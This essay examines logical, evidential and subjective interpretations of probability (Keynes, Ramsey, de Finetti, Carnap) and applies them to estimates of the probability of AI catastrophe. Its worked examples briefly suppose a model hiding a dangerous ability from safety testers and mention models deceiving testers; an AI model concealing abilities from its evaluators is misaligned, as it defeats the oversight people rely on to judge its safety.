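# Logical and evidential interpretations of probability and the risk of AI catastrophe

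## Three things a probability of AI catastrophe could mean

P(doom) is the probability that someone assigns to AI causing a catastrophe. The expression began around 2009 as shorthand on internet forums. It reached the newspapers in 2023, when prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public about AI. Estimates now range from below 0.01% to above 99%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, points out that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom).

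Some of the spread comes from different definitions of "doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* defines it as human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation, and sets no date. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, considers the chance that AI destroys humanity within the next few thousand years. Destruction here includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a future in which AI systems hold political power but people still run their private lives. In a survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used a test that is easier to check: the number of people killed within some five-year period exceeds a tenth of the world's population at the start of that period.

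A disaster that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would count as a catastrophe under the Institute's definition, but humanity would have survived it in the philosophers' sense. A permanent loss of human autonomy that killed no one would meet only the philosophers' definition. One person can also consistently give different probabilities under different assumptions about the pace of AI progress. The median expert in the Institute's survey put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid.

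Suppose, though, that Ann and Ben agree on what they are estimating. Both mean human extinction, or an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, caused by AI before 2100, with no further conditions. They have read the same reports on AI, but Ann says 2% and Ben says 40%. Whether either has made a mistake depends on what a probability is.

### Support, confidence and chance

Philosophers use the word for three main concepts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out side by side.

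Evidential probability is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim. When a geologist says that, given the seismological data, California will probably have a major earthquake this decade, she is talking about how strongly the data support that prediction. Likewise, in a criminal investigation there may be a fact about how strongly the evidence supports each suspect's guilt, and the detectives can be wrong about it. If Ann means her 2% in this way, her claim is about what the reports support.

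A credence is a person's actual degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. If Ann's 2% is a credence, it describes her state of mind, and the reports only help explain how she arrived at that number. *The AI Risk Spectrum* defines p(doom) in this sense, as a "subjective probability", with each estimate reflecting one person's judgement of matters such as how soon powerful AI will arrive and how hard it will be to control.

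Physical chance is a property of a system in the world. A radium atom, for example, has a certain chance of decaying within 10,000 years, whatever anyone thinks about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* uses an example from the philosopher Patrick Maher to distinguish physical chance from probability given evidence. If you know only that a coin has either two heads or two tails, its physical chance of landing heads is 0 or 1, but the probability of heads given your evidence is ½.

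How strongly the evidence supports a claim is different from how confident people are in it, though the two are easy to confuse because sensible people try to make their confidence follow the evidence. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference with a case in which the evidence weighs heavily against a hypothesis but everyone is irrationally certain of it. Everyone's credence is then 1, while the evidential probability is low. Some philosophers doubt that evidential probability exists at all. Frank Ramsey, writing in 1926, could not perceive any such relation between evidence and claim, and he based his theory of probability on degrees of belief instead.

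### The rules

Much of the mathematics is common ground. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov gave it its standard form in 1933, and for claims, as opposed to sets of outcomes, its elementary axioms come to this:

- P(A) ≥ 0 for every claim A.
- P(T) = 1 if T is a truth of logic.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

It follows that the probability of not-A is 1 − P(A), and that a narrow claim can never be more probable than a wider one that it entails. People's answers do not always fit this pattern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, and others for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would do so. The second cause looks like a special case of the first, yet the median answer was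 10% for the second and 5% for the first. No respondent saw both questions, so the survey does not show that any individual was inconsistent, though anyone who gave both answers would seem to be.

The probability axioms constrain starting probabilities very little. They assign 1 to logical truths and 0 to contradictions, and otherwise only relate some probabilities to others. For example, infinitely many assignments of probabilities to the six faces of a die satisfy the axioms, only one of which describes a fair die.

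The probability of A given B, or conditional probability, is a ratio:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) > 0.

Cappelen and colleagues use conditional probabilities to estimate p(doom). They describe four layers of protection for humanity. Scientific barriers may keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity may ban the research. Failing that, powerful systems may have goals that keep them from destroying us, or people may be able to detect and disable the dangerous ones. Doom requires every layer to fail, so they multiply the probabilities that each layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. If Ben puts each of the four at 80%, he gets about 41%. If Ann puts each at 38%, she gets about 2%. Ben's probability for each layer is roughly twice Ann's, which makes his p(doom) about twenty times hers.

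Conditional probabilities also govern learning. Suppose a person becomes certain of some evidence E and of nothing stronger. The rule of conditionalizing requires that her new probability for any claim X be her old probability for X given E:

P_new(X) = P_old(X | E).

The probability of a claim before the evidence under discussion comes in is its prior, and the probability afterwards is its posterior. Bayes' theorem connects the two. For a hypothesis h and evidence e,

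P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

The same equation holds for not-h. Dividing one by the other removes P(e), which is usually the hardest term to estimate, and leaves Bayes' rule in odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds of h are P(h) / P(not-h), so a probability of 2% means odds of 1 to 49, and 40% means odds of 2 to 3. The likelihood ratio is P(e | h) / P(e | not-h), the probability of the evidence e if h is true divided by its probability if h is false.

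Suppose a laboratory now reports that one of its models hid a dangerous ability during safety tests, and that Ann and Ben both think such a report is four times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Ann's odds go from 1:49 to 4:49, which is a probability of about 7.5%. Ben's go from 2:3 to 8:3, or about 73%. Although they agree on the strength of the evidence, their probabilities are now further apart in percentage points. Ben's odds are still about 33 times Ann's. A third person who began at exactly 0 would not have moved, because zero odds stay at zero whatever the likelihood ratio.

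### What a personalist requires

Personalists hold that probabilities are credences. They require a rational person only to have coherent credences, meaning ones that obey the axioms of probability, and to update them by conditionalizing on new evidence. This is the orthodox Bayesian position associated with the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti.

In the usual argument for coherence, a credence of 10% is a readiness to buy or sell, for 10 pence, a bet that pays £1 if the claim is true. Suppose someone gives 10% to a catastrophe that begins with AI systems seizing power, 10% to one that begins with terrorists misusing AI, and only 15% to one or the other. If a catastrophe cannot begin both ways, an opponent can sell her the two separate bets for 20 pence and buy the combined bet from her for 15. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the opponent is certain to gain 5 pence.

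Betting on the end of the world is odd because the winner could not collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man who, at the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world came to an end. The standard response is to identify a credence with the price a person regards as fair for a bet, whether or not she would ever place it or could ever collect on it. The argument then no longer depends on anyone being around to pay out, though it still assumes that degrees of belief work like prices.

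Coherence rules out some combinations of probabilities. If Ben announces 40% but also thinks that each of the four layers of protection has only an even chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, a personalist will point out that those chances imply about 6%. But a personalist cannot object to a starting point. A person could be certain that some particular sentence rules the universe and break neither of the two rules. Many Bayesians find this too lax and add requirements, such as that nobody give probability 0 to anything possible. Someone who adds such a requirement has given up personalism in the strict sense, even if she still calls her probabilities subjective.

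### Ann and Ben

For a personalist, then, Ann and Ben can disagree without either having made an error in reasoning. Before they read the reports, Ann's credence in a catastrophe, conditional on the reports' contents, was 2%, and Ben's was 40%. After reading them, each conditionalized and adopted that credence. The axioms of probability don't require the two conditional credences to be equal.

Someone who believes that a body of evidence supports each claim to one definite degree will not accept this. If the evidence Ann and Ben share supports catastrophe to degree 0.02, Ben's probability is too high. If the degree is 0.4, Ann's is too low, and if it is 0.1, both are wrong. At least one of them has misjudged the evidence, and what happens by 2100 will not show which. Ben's 40% could be exactly what the evidence supported even if no catastrophe ever happens, just as ½ was the right answer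 about the coin that turned out to have two tails.

Real disagreements can be much wider than theirs. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried participants, all experts in the field, put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records at predicting world events), put it at 0.12%. The odds differ by a factor of about 200. With a gap this large, it is hard not to feel that someone has made a mistake, and that feeling is a good part of the appeal of evidential probability. But it is a weak argument by itself, since a personalist can say that the two groups started with very different prior probabilities.

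A third reaction is to ask what evidence each number is relative to. Evidential support is a relation between a claim and some evidence, so "the probability is 40%" is incomplete until the speaker specifies the evidence, just as "the station is two miles north" is incomplete until the speaker says north of where. Ann and Ben have not specified theirs. They have read the same reports, but their other experience differs. Perhaps Ann has spent twenty years watching software projects miss their deadlines, and Ben has spent as long studying arms races. If each number is relative to everything that person knows, the two numbers concern different bodies of evidence and may both be correct. If both are relative to the reports alone, Ann and Ben contradict each other, but it is doubtful that either has tried to work out what the reports would support for a reader who knew nothing else.

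So a person who wants p(doom) to measure evidence, and not just temperament, has to say which evidence the number is relative to. It could be a set of documents, everything the speaker knows, or everything that anyone knows. They also have to say how that evidence is related to a catastrophe that has never happened, and whether the relation is a matter of logic, as John Maynard Keynes believed. Finally, they have to say whether Ann and Ben would have to give the same number if they had exactly the same evidence.

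## Keynes's probability relation and Ramsey's objection that he could not perceive it

The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), gave the first systematic account of probability as a logical relation. Most arguments that people rely on, in science and in daily life, do not prove their conclusions, but some are much better than others. Keynes wanted a logic for these arguments, whereas earlier logicians had concentrated on conclusive ones.

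### Premises and conclusions

Let h be a set of premises and a a conclusion. If knowing h justifies a rational belief in a of degree α, then Keynes said that a probability relation of degree α holds between them, and he wrote

a/h = α.

The stroke means "given", not division, and a modern author would write P(a | h) = α. The relation is at its maximum when h makes a certain, and at its minimum when h rules a out. In between, h goes part of the way towards establishing a, and when h makes a very probable, a "very nearly follows" from it, loosely speaking.

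Keynes thought that nobody could define the probability relation in simpler terms, so he pointed to examples. When people say that Darwin gave good grounds for accepting natural selection, they mean that his evidence supports his conclusion whether or not anyone believes it, not just that they feel inclined to agree with him.

The relation is therefore different from anybody's confidence, even a rational person's. Peden (2021), in *Probability and arguments*, compares it with contradiction. Anyone who wants true beliefs should avoid contradictory ones, but "contradiction" does not mean "something to avoid believing". The relation also does not depend on how the world happens to be. If every AI model a laboratory has tested obeyed an order to shut down, then for Keynes the degree to which this record supports the claim that the next model will obey depends only on what the two statements say.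 The degree of support would be the same even if, unknown to anyone, the tested models were quite unlike the next one.

Keynes distinguished primary propositions, which do not mention probability, from secondary propositions, which say that a probability relation holds. "AI will cause a catastrophe before 2100" is a primary proposition, and "The published research supports a catastrophe before 2100 to degree 0.1" is a secondary one. Nobody today knows whether the primary proposition is true, but someone could know the secondary one. If she also knew the research, it would be rational for her to believe in a catastrophe to degree 0.1. On this account, someone who thinks a catastrophe is probable because he has misjudged his evidence is irrational, even if the catastrophe happens.

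Keynes thought people come to know secondary propositions because they are directly acquainted with some logical relations, much as they are with their own sensations. Someone who has a sensation of yellow, and understands the words, can know without any argument that yellow is a colour. Similarly, he thought, someone who considers premises and a conclusion together can sometimes perceive how strongly the premises support the conclusion. Keynes held that logic "can never be made purely mechanical" because every argument depends at some point on such a perception, even when a logician has broken the reasoning into steps so small that the relations are easy to see.

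### What a bare p(doom) leaves out

Keynes compared a probability without evidence to a distance without a starting point. He thought saying "b is probable" was as useless as saying "b is equal" or "b is greater than". When people call something probable without stating the evidence, they leave the listener to supply it.

In *Critical Notices*, his review of Keynes's book for the journal *Mind*, the philosopher C. D. Broad (1922) explained how probability differs from proof. If p implies q, and p is true, one can assert q without mentioning p again, but probability doesn't allow this. Suppose that a set of reports gives catastrophe a probability of 10%, and that everything in the reports is true. One still can't conclude that the probability of catastrophe is 10% without referring to the reports, because further evidence could change the figure without making anything in them false. Broad's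 own example is a man who has swallowed arsenic. If that is all you know about him, he will very probably be dead within half an hour. If you then learn that he has also taken an emetic, his death is much less probable, but neither probability is more correct than the other.

When a researcher tells an interviewer only that her p(doom) is 10%, the listener has to guess what evidence she is basing it on. Keynes said that speakers who leave the evidence out may tacitly mean either the considerations they have in mind at the moment or everything they know. A researcher who has spent the morning reading about models that deceive their testers has different considerations in mind than she would after a week of trying to get a model to book a flight, though what she knows would hardly differ. Leaving out the starting point of a distance rarely causes trouble because the listener can see where the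 speaker is standing, but a listener can't see what evidence an interviewee is taking into account.

On the elliptical reading, someone can also revise a p(doom) without having been wrong before. In the earlier example, Ann went from 2% to about 7.5% when she learned that a model had hidden a dangerous ability. For Keynes, 2% is still the probability on her old evidence, just as a walker who has arrived was still three miles away when he set out. To show that Ann was wrong before, a critic would have to show that she misjudged the evidence she had then.

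Broad asked why, if both of the poisoned man's probabilities are correct, everybody prefers the one that takes the emetic into account. He called the question "extremely puzzling" and did not think that Keynes's discussion of evidential weight, the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability, had fully answered it.

### Ramsey's criticisms

Frank Ramsey was a second-year undergraduate at Cambridge when he reviewed the *Treatise* in January 1922. He asked what probability relation could hold between "my carpet is blue" and "Napoleon was a great general". In *Ramsey and Keynes revisited*, Gerrard (2023) thinks that Keynes had an answer, since he allowed that some pairs of statements have no probability relation and formally defined irrelevance. Ramsey made a fuller attack in "Truth and Probability". He read part of it to a Cambridge society in 1926, and it was published in 1931, after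 his death at the age of 26.

Keynes said that people perceive probability relations, at least in some cases. Ramsey's basic objection was that he did not perceive them, and he said that if they existed, somebody would have to persuade him of it by argument. *Ramsey's psychological theory of belief* points out that this is a psychological argument. One man's failure to find the relations by introspection cannot show that they do not exist, and Keynes had already written that some people have more logical intuition than others and that some probability relations may be beyond everyone's ability to perceive. But this reply is awkward to make to Ramsey, who was a very gifted logician, and it would also allow a believer in the relations to dismiss any doubter.

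A better reply draws on Broad's observation that judgements about which evidence is relevant ultimately rest on direct insight, as judgements about deductive validity do. Suppose someone accepts that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, but can't see why Socrates must be mortal. Any argument meant to convince him will contain a step of the same sort, whose validity he will also have to see. If the need for insight discredits probability relations, it discredits deduction as well.

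This shows that Keynes's appeal to insight was respectable, but not that people have the insight. We can show that a deduction is bad by describing a case where its premises are true and its conclusion false. No comparable test exists for judgements of probability, because even an excellent probabilistic argument can have true premises and a false conclusion.

Ramsey also described what he did when someone asked how probable one statement made another. He imagined that the first was all he knew and guessed how confident he would then be of the second, rather than contemplating the two statements and looking for a relation. If the result seemed foolish, he considered what a wise man would think. A Keynesian can accept this as a description of how people find out what evidence supports, and still ask why the wise man's confidence is better than the fool's. If it is better because it fits the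 evidence, Ramsey is relying on the relation he said he could not perceive.

Ramsey suspected that other people did not perceive the relations either, because they agreed so little about them. Everyone accepted the general laws of probability, but hardly anyone could say what the probability was in a particular case. He compared this to a world in which everybody knew the laws of geometry but nobody could tell whether a given object was round or square.

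Estimates of p(doom) seem to support Ramsey's objection. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the worried experts and the sceptics still disagreed widely after spending time on each other's arguments. A Keynesian can reply that the participants did not share all their evidence, so their estimates may describe different relations. That is true, but it is unlikely to explain the whole of such a large gap. She can add that people agree much more about comparisons than about numbers. A sceptic and a worried expert can both see that a model hiding a dangerous ability from its testers makes catastrophe more probable. If seeing this is perceiving a probability relation, then people do perceive some of them. But the comparison does not supply the number that people want when they ask for a p(doom).

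Ramsey argued that if probability were a logical relation, it should be easiest to see between the simplest statements, as entailment is. But he thought nobody would claim to be sure how probable "This is red" makes "That is blue", or even whether the probability is above or below a third. People do agree that a coin has a probability of ½ of landing heads, but none of them can state exactly the evidence to which this ½ is relative, which would have to include whatever they know about coins, hands, tables and how people toss things.

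Keynes's theory allows a reply in the case of the coin. Keynes recognised what he called uncompleted knowledge, in which a person passes from one proposition to another without being able to say which logical relation she has relied on. He also noted that people remember many things as known while forgetting how they came to know them. A person also needs to state only that the coin has two faces, that it will spin many times, and that nothing known about it favours either face. The rest of the evidence is irrelevant, so leaving it unstated doesn't change the probability.

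The red and blue case is harder. A Keynesian may say that the relation between two short sentences need not be easy to perceive, since Fermat's last theorem takes one line to state and took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. But they knew all along what a proof would look like, whereas nobody knows what would settle how far "This is red" supports "That is blue". It seems better to say that one piece of information about one thing supports hardly any conclusion about another, and that no exact number describes the support. Peden similarly suggests that an imprecise probability may suit totally unfamiliar subjects better than ½. Ramsey had foreseen something like this and replied that a relation about which one can say so little would be of little use to science, and that it was strange to suppose that an exact number suddenly comes into existence after, say, the 233rd observation.

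In both cases, people agree when the evidence includes a known frequency or an obvious symmetry, and not otherwise. Complexity has little to do with it. This fits Keynes's theory fairly well, because he thought only a few favourable kinds of case had numerical probabilities. It is a problem for p(doom), which is based on neither a frequency nor a symmetry. The reply about the coin doesn't carry over to AI either, because people know what they can leave out when they judge a coin, while much of the disagreement about AI is over what is relevant. For example, people disagree about whether we can learn anything from the history of other dangerous technologies.

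Finally, Ramsey accused Keynes of inconsistency. Keynes said that once the premises are given, what is probable is objective and independent of anyone's opinion. But he also said that the degree of probability that it is rational for us to entertain "does not presume perfect logical insight", and depends partly on which secondary propositions we happen to know. Otherwise, he feared, we should be "altogether adrift in the unknown". Ramsey could not see how both could be true. If there is just one relation between the premises and the conclusion, and we don't know it, we cannot tell how far to believe the conclusion. Gerrard regards this as a fundamental tension running through the whole *Treatise*.

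This is the most serious problem for the theory as Keynes wrote it. The natural repair is to separate two things he conflated: how strongly the evidence supports a claim and how confident a person of limited ability can reasonably be. Consider the claim that the millionth digit of π is 7. Mathematics determines the digit, so for a perfect logician the probability is 0 or 1 on any evidence. A person who has not calculated the digit would sensibly say 1/10. That is a reasonable degree of confidence for someone who cannot see the logical relation, not a mistake or a third relation besides those that give 0 and 1.

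The repair implies that if the evidence about AI supports catastrophe to some definite degree, but no human being can perceive that degree, then there is a correct p(doom) that nobody can use. Ann and Ben would be like two people guessing a digit of π without a computer and without even knowing that there are ten digits to choose from. Besides claiming that the relation exists, a defender of evidential probability therefore needs some way of finding out, at least roughly, what it is.

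### What Ramsey put in its place

Ramsey started from actual belief. To believe something to a certain degree is to be disposed to act in certain ways, and a person's bets reveal the degree. In this sense everybody bets all the time, as when someone walks to the station, betting that the train will run. The axioms of probability are then rules of consistency, as in the betting argument for coherence. Ramsey asked for more than the strict personalist does, because he added a second standard, which he called human logic: "we judge mental habits by whether they work". If a man always reacts in the same way to yellow toadstools, his best degree of confidence that one is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. This was Ramsey's answer to the question about the wise man, whose habits lead more often to the truth. But Gerrard reports that Ramsey later saw that the test fails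 when there are very few instances. We can check a forecaster's habits on elections and wars, but not on AI catastrophes, because there is no series of them to use.

### "So far I yield to Ramsey"

At the end of January 1922, Keynes wrote to Broad that Ramsey and other young men at Cambridge were "quite obdurate" and could raise some very damaging criticisms, but that he was very confident they were wrong. But in May 1926 he wrote to F. M. Urban, the German translator of the *Treatise*, that much in the book was unsatisfactory and that the ultimate theory might differ considerably from his own.

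Keynes answered Ramsey publicly in an essay on him in *Essays in Biography* (1933). He agreed that the calculus of probabilities is only a set of rules for keeping degrees of belief consistent. But he wrote that the degrees of belief themselves are "part of our human outfit, perhaps given us merely by natural selection", and so closer to perception and memory than to formal logic. Scholars have argued ever since about his next sentence: "So far I yield to Ramsey – I think he is right."

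Keynes did not fully accept Ramsey's view. He thought that Ramsey had not yet distinguished rational degrees of belief from belief in general, and that calling induction a useful mental habit did not fully explain it. He did not comment on measuring belief by bets.

Bradley Bateman argued in 1987 that Keynes had changed his mind and accepted that probabilities are subjective degrees of belief. A year later, Anna Carabelli called the concession "lip-service" and maintained that Keynes's views had not changed in substance. Rod O'Donnell also sees continuity. He thinks Keynes granted only that Ramsey's results follow from Ramsey's axioms, without accepting the axioms. Jochen Runde takes a middle position, that Keynes gave up the logical relations but still believed that many probabilities have no numerical value. In a second paper on the dispute, *Keynes, Ramsey, and Pragmatism*, Gerrard (2023)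 agrees with Bateman about the influence of Ramsey's philosophy but denies that Keynes ever accepted measurable subjective probabilities. He points out that Bateman has to assume Keynes accepted them, since Keynes never mentions the betting method.

O'Donnell's reading is hard to square with the passage. Just before he yields, Keynes says that the basis of our degrees of belief is part of the "human outfit", a claim that doesn't follow from anyone's axioms. This looks like a real retreat from the view that people perceive objective relations between propositions, though Runde and Gerrard seem right that it stopped short of Ramsey's numerical degrees of belief. The retreat doesn't settle whether Keynes's original theory was true. But he would not give up the distinction between rational and merely consistent degrees of belief, and that is the point that matters for p(doom). Without that distinction,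 neither Ann nor Ben could be wrong as long as their beliefs were consistent.

### Why personalism prevailed

Zappia and Basili's *Keynes and Ramsey, once more* credits the *Treatise* with provoking the view that came to dominate the twentieth century. Ramsey did not live to develop that view. Bruno de Finetti reached similar conclusions independently in Italy, and in 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage turned the approach into a general theory of decision. Savage showed that if a person's preferences among actions meet certain conditions, she chooses as if she assigned one definite credence to every claim and one definite value to every outcome, and maximised expected value. Economists made this their standard account of choice under uncertainty.

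Savage's view is attractive because it offers a number for every probability and a way to get it, by observing or imagining choices. Keynes left many probabilities without numbers, and the rest depended on an insight that people might not have. A personalist also doesn't have to explain where priors come from, which Keynes's successors found hardest to explain.

De Finetti also showed that someone can learn from experience without perceiving a logical relation or relying on an objective link between past and future. Suppose Ann is going to toss an unfamiliar coin over and over, and considers any two sequences of the same length equally probable if they contain the same number of heads. De Finetti proved that her credences must then match those of someone who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of landing heads. Unless she has ruled out some possible values of that chance from the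 start, her credence in heads on the next toss will move towards the frequency she observes.

Personalists could also promise that differences in priors would matter less as evidence accumulates. Suppose that Ann and Ben, who began at 2% and 40%, receive ten independent reports, and that both consider each report four times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Together the reports multiply the odds by about a million. Ann and Ben both end up above 99.99%, so it hardly matters that Ben's odds are still about 33 times Ann's. This works well for coins and clinical trials, but the promise is weak for AI catastrophe, because people disagree about the likelihood ratios as well as the priors, the reports are rarely independent, and the observation that would settle the matter is the catastrophe itself.

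Peden has traced several philosophers who kept Keynes's relation but changed nearly everything else. The economist Roy Harrod agreed that probability relates premises to conclusions but denied that evidence-free premises give a conclusion any probability. Donald Williams tried to explain the relation by counting. If 90% of swans are white, someone who argues "this is a swan, so it is white" once for every swan will be right 90% of the time, and Williams took that to be what a probability of 90% means. Henry Kyburg built a theory of probability intervals on known frequencies. Frederick Benenson, writing in the 1980s, made probability relative to all the statistics that humans could in principle collect at the time. His theory gives no probability where there are no sample frequencies, so it would presumably give no p(doom).

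The Australian philosopher David Stove came closest to reversing Ramsey's complaint. Ramsey had said that people know the general laws of probability but almost no particular cases. Stove thought that people know many particular cases, such as that if exactly one of Abe, Barry and Charlie is a raven, the probability that it is Abe is 1/3. He thought they lack any general rule that is both informative and true, because each candidate fails when applied to some artificial word. One such word is "rog", which Peden defines as a raven if observed before 2020 and a frog if observed later.

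Peden concedes that the relational view is unpopular now, but he takes the variety of its defenders as a sign that it is robust, since an objection to one version may not apply to the others. He compares Keynes and these five successors on five questions, such as whether claims have probabilities before any evidence comes in and whether probabilities can be imprecise, and the six do not all agree on any of them. Ramsey could have read this record differently, because even people convinced that the relation exists could not agree about what it is like. To answer him, someone would have to produce a method of calculating the degree of support from the statements themselves, so that it no longer mattered who could perceive it.

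## Carnap's inductive logic and why it did not yield a single confirmation function

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap spent most of his time from 1942 until his death in 1970 on a method of this kind. He outlined it in *On Inductive Logic* (1945), which he followed with a long book, *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Like Keynes, he held that the probability of a hypothesis on some evidence is a logical relation between sentences. He thought it futile to argue about whether probability is really this relation or a long-run frequency, because these are different concepts and science needs both.

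### State descriptions

Carnap began with a small artificial language containing names for things, predicates for properties, and the words "not", "and" and "or". Suppose the names a, b and c stand for three AI models, and the only predicate is F, which means "obeys an order to shut down". A state description is a sentence that specifies whether each predicate applies to each named thing. This language has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 state descriptions, ranging from "Fa and Fb and Fc", in which all three models obey, to "not Fa and not Fb and not Fc", in which none does.

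For any other sentence, we can list the state descriptions in which it is true. "Fa" is true in four of the eight. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every state description in which the first is true. Carnap treated probability as a partial version of this, in which the second sentence is true in only some of those state descriptions. To express how large a part that is, he needed a measure m, which gives each state description a positive number so that the numbers add up to 1. The m-value of any other sentence is the sum over the state descriptions in which it is true. The confirmation function is then

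c(h, e) = m(h and e) / m(e).

If c(h, e) = 3/4, then the state descriptions in which h and e are both true carry three quarters of the weight of those in which e is true. Carnap required e to be all the evidence a person has when she applies the function to her own beliefs.

The formula is the usual ratio for conditional probability, so every confirmation function obeys the probability axioms. But there are infinitely many measures to choose from, even for three models and one predicate. Carnap wrote that without further rules, this part of the theory is "quite useless for application", since it only lets us calculate some probabilities from others.

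Carnap found it compelling that logic should treat all individuals alike, so he required that state descriptions get the same weight if they differ only in which individuals have which properties. If the evidence is only that models a and b obeyed, there is no logical reason to expect obedience from c more than from d. This requirement, which he called symmetry, narrows the choice of measures but still leaves infinitely many.

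### Equal weights and m*

Giving each of the eight state descriptions a weight of 1/8 may seem fair, but it makes evidence about other individuals irrelevant to whether c obeys. Before any evidence, the probability that c obeys is 1/2. If we learn that a has obeyed, it is still 1/2. "Fa" is true in four state descriptions, with a total weight of 1/2, and "Fc" is also true in two of these, with a total weight of 1/4, so c(Fc, Fa) = 1/2. Carnap showed that, in a language with 101 individuals, equal weights still give a probability of 1/2 that the last one has a property after the other hundred have turned out to have it. They would also give 1/2 if none of the hundred had it.

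Carnap's preferred measure, m*, groups the state descriptions by how many individuals have the property. It gives each group the same weight and divides that weight equally among the state descriptions in the group.

| Models that obey | Number of state descriptions | Equal weights: weight of each | m*: weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Two | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| One | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
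| None | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The probability that c obeys still starts at 1/2. But "Fa and Fc" is true when all three models obey (1/4) and when only a and c do (1/12), which makes 1/3 in total, while m*(Fa) is 1/2. The corresponding confirmation function, c*, therefore gives

c*(Fc, Fa) = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.

If b obeys as well, the probability rises to 3/4.

Past cases now count because, before any observations, m* gives more weight to uniform worlds, in which the models all behave alike. Philosophers had often tried to justify induction by a principle that nature is uniform, and Carnap hoped to replace this principle with a definition. But the definition needs a defence too, and he admitted that nothing immediately recognisable in it justified choosing c* and that the case for c* rested on its consequences. He never claimed that c* was the only adequate function, or even the best.

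### The λ-continuum

In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), Carnap treated c* as one member of an infinite family. Suppose that every individual belongs to exactly one of k kinds, and that s_j of the s individuals observed so far belong to kind j. The probability that the next individual belongs to kind j is

(s_j + λ/k) / (s + λ).

Here k is the number of kinds that the language distinguishes, and λ is a positive number that determines how slowly experience changes the probability. The formula works as if we had seen λ imaginary individuals, spread evenly over the k kinds, before making any real observations. When the number of real observations equals λ, the observed frequency and the starting value of 1/k count equally.

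If λ is close to 0, the probability almost equals the observed frequency, so after three models out of three have obeyed, the probability that the next will obey is close to 1. If λ is very large, the probability stays close to 1/k, as with equal weights. Setting λ equal to k gives c*. With two kinds and one obedient model, the probability that the next model will obey is again (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 2/3.

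Carnap derived the formula from a set of axioms. The most important one makes the probability of kind j depend only on s and s_j, and not on how the remaining observations divide among the other kinds. With only two kinds, all the remaining observations are of one kind, so the axiom excludes nothing. Using the formula for two kinds therefore requires the extra assumption that the probability rises linearly with s_j.

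### Seventy-six years without a catastrophe

To see how much depends on λ, suppose each year of AI research is an individual of one of two kinds, with or without an AI catastrophe. The 76 years from 1950 to 2026 had no catastrophe, so s = 76, s_j = 0 and k = 2, and the probability of a catastrophe in the next year is (λ/2)/(76 + λ). This is about 0.07% if λ is 0.1, 1.3% if λ is 2, and 10.4% if λ is 20.

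These numbers illustrate the formula and are not estimates of the risk. The calculation assumes that a year in the 1950s, when a computer filled a room, is as good evidence about next year as 2025 is. Carnap would not have accepted this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, he required symmetry only where we do not already know of properties that distinguish the individuals. We also could not have observed a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to count the years.

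But the example does show that Carnap's theory allows very different probabilities given the same evidence, language and axioms. The largest of the three results is about 160 times the smallest. If we apply the formula repeatedly until 2100, adding each year without a catastrophe to the record, the probability of at least one catastrophe is about 3%, 49% or 99.7%. Ann and Ben could both follow Carnap and disagree more widely than they already do.

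In 1952 Carnap thought people could choose λ much as they choose a saw or a car, and change it if it worked badly. This is reasonable advice for someone who makes thousands of weather predictions, but it doesn't help with an event that has never happened and might leave nobody to change the method. Carnap later moved away from his 1952 view and gave more weight to reasons that don't depend on particular experiences.

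Such reasons are hard to find, because no value of λ is best in every possible world. A small λ suits a world in which some kinds are much more common than others, and a large λ suits one in which all kinds are about equally common. Carnap pointed out that for any two inductive methods, the first does better under some state descriptions. More troublingly, Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that for c*, and for any other confirmation function that a computer could calculate in the same way, there is a computable pattern whose probability never approaches 1, even if every observation fits it. Carnap agreed that scientists' methods might have to depend on which hypotheses people had proposed. That is sensible, but the resulting probability would no longer be a relation between evidence and hypothesis alone.

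### Changing the words

The result also depends on k. Someone might divide catastrophes into misuse by terrorists, loss of control, and a war fought with AI weapons, which together with quiet years makes four kinds of year. Someone else might keep a single kind of catastrophe and divide quiet years into those with slow, moderate and rapid progress. The probability of a catastrophe in the next year would then be as follows.

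| λ | Two kinds of year | Three kinds of catastrophe, one kind of quiet year | One kind of catastrophe, three kinds of quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07% | 0.10% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 10.4% | 15.6% | 5.2% |

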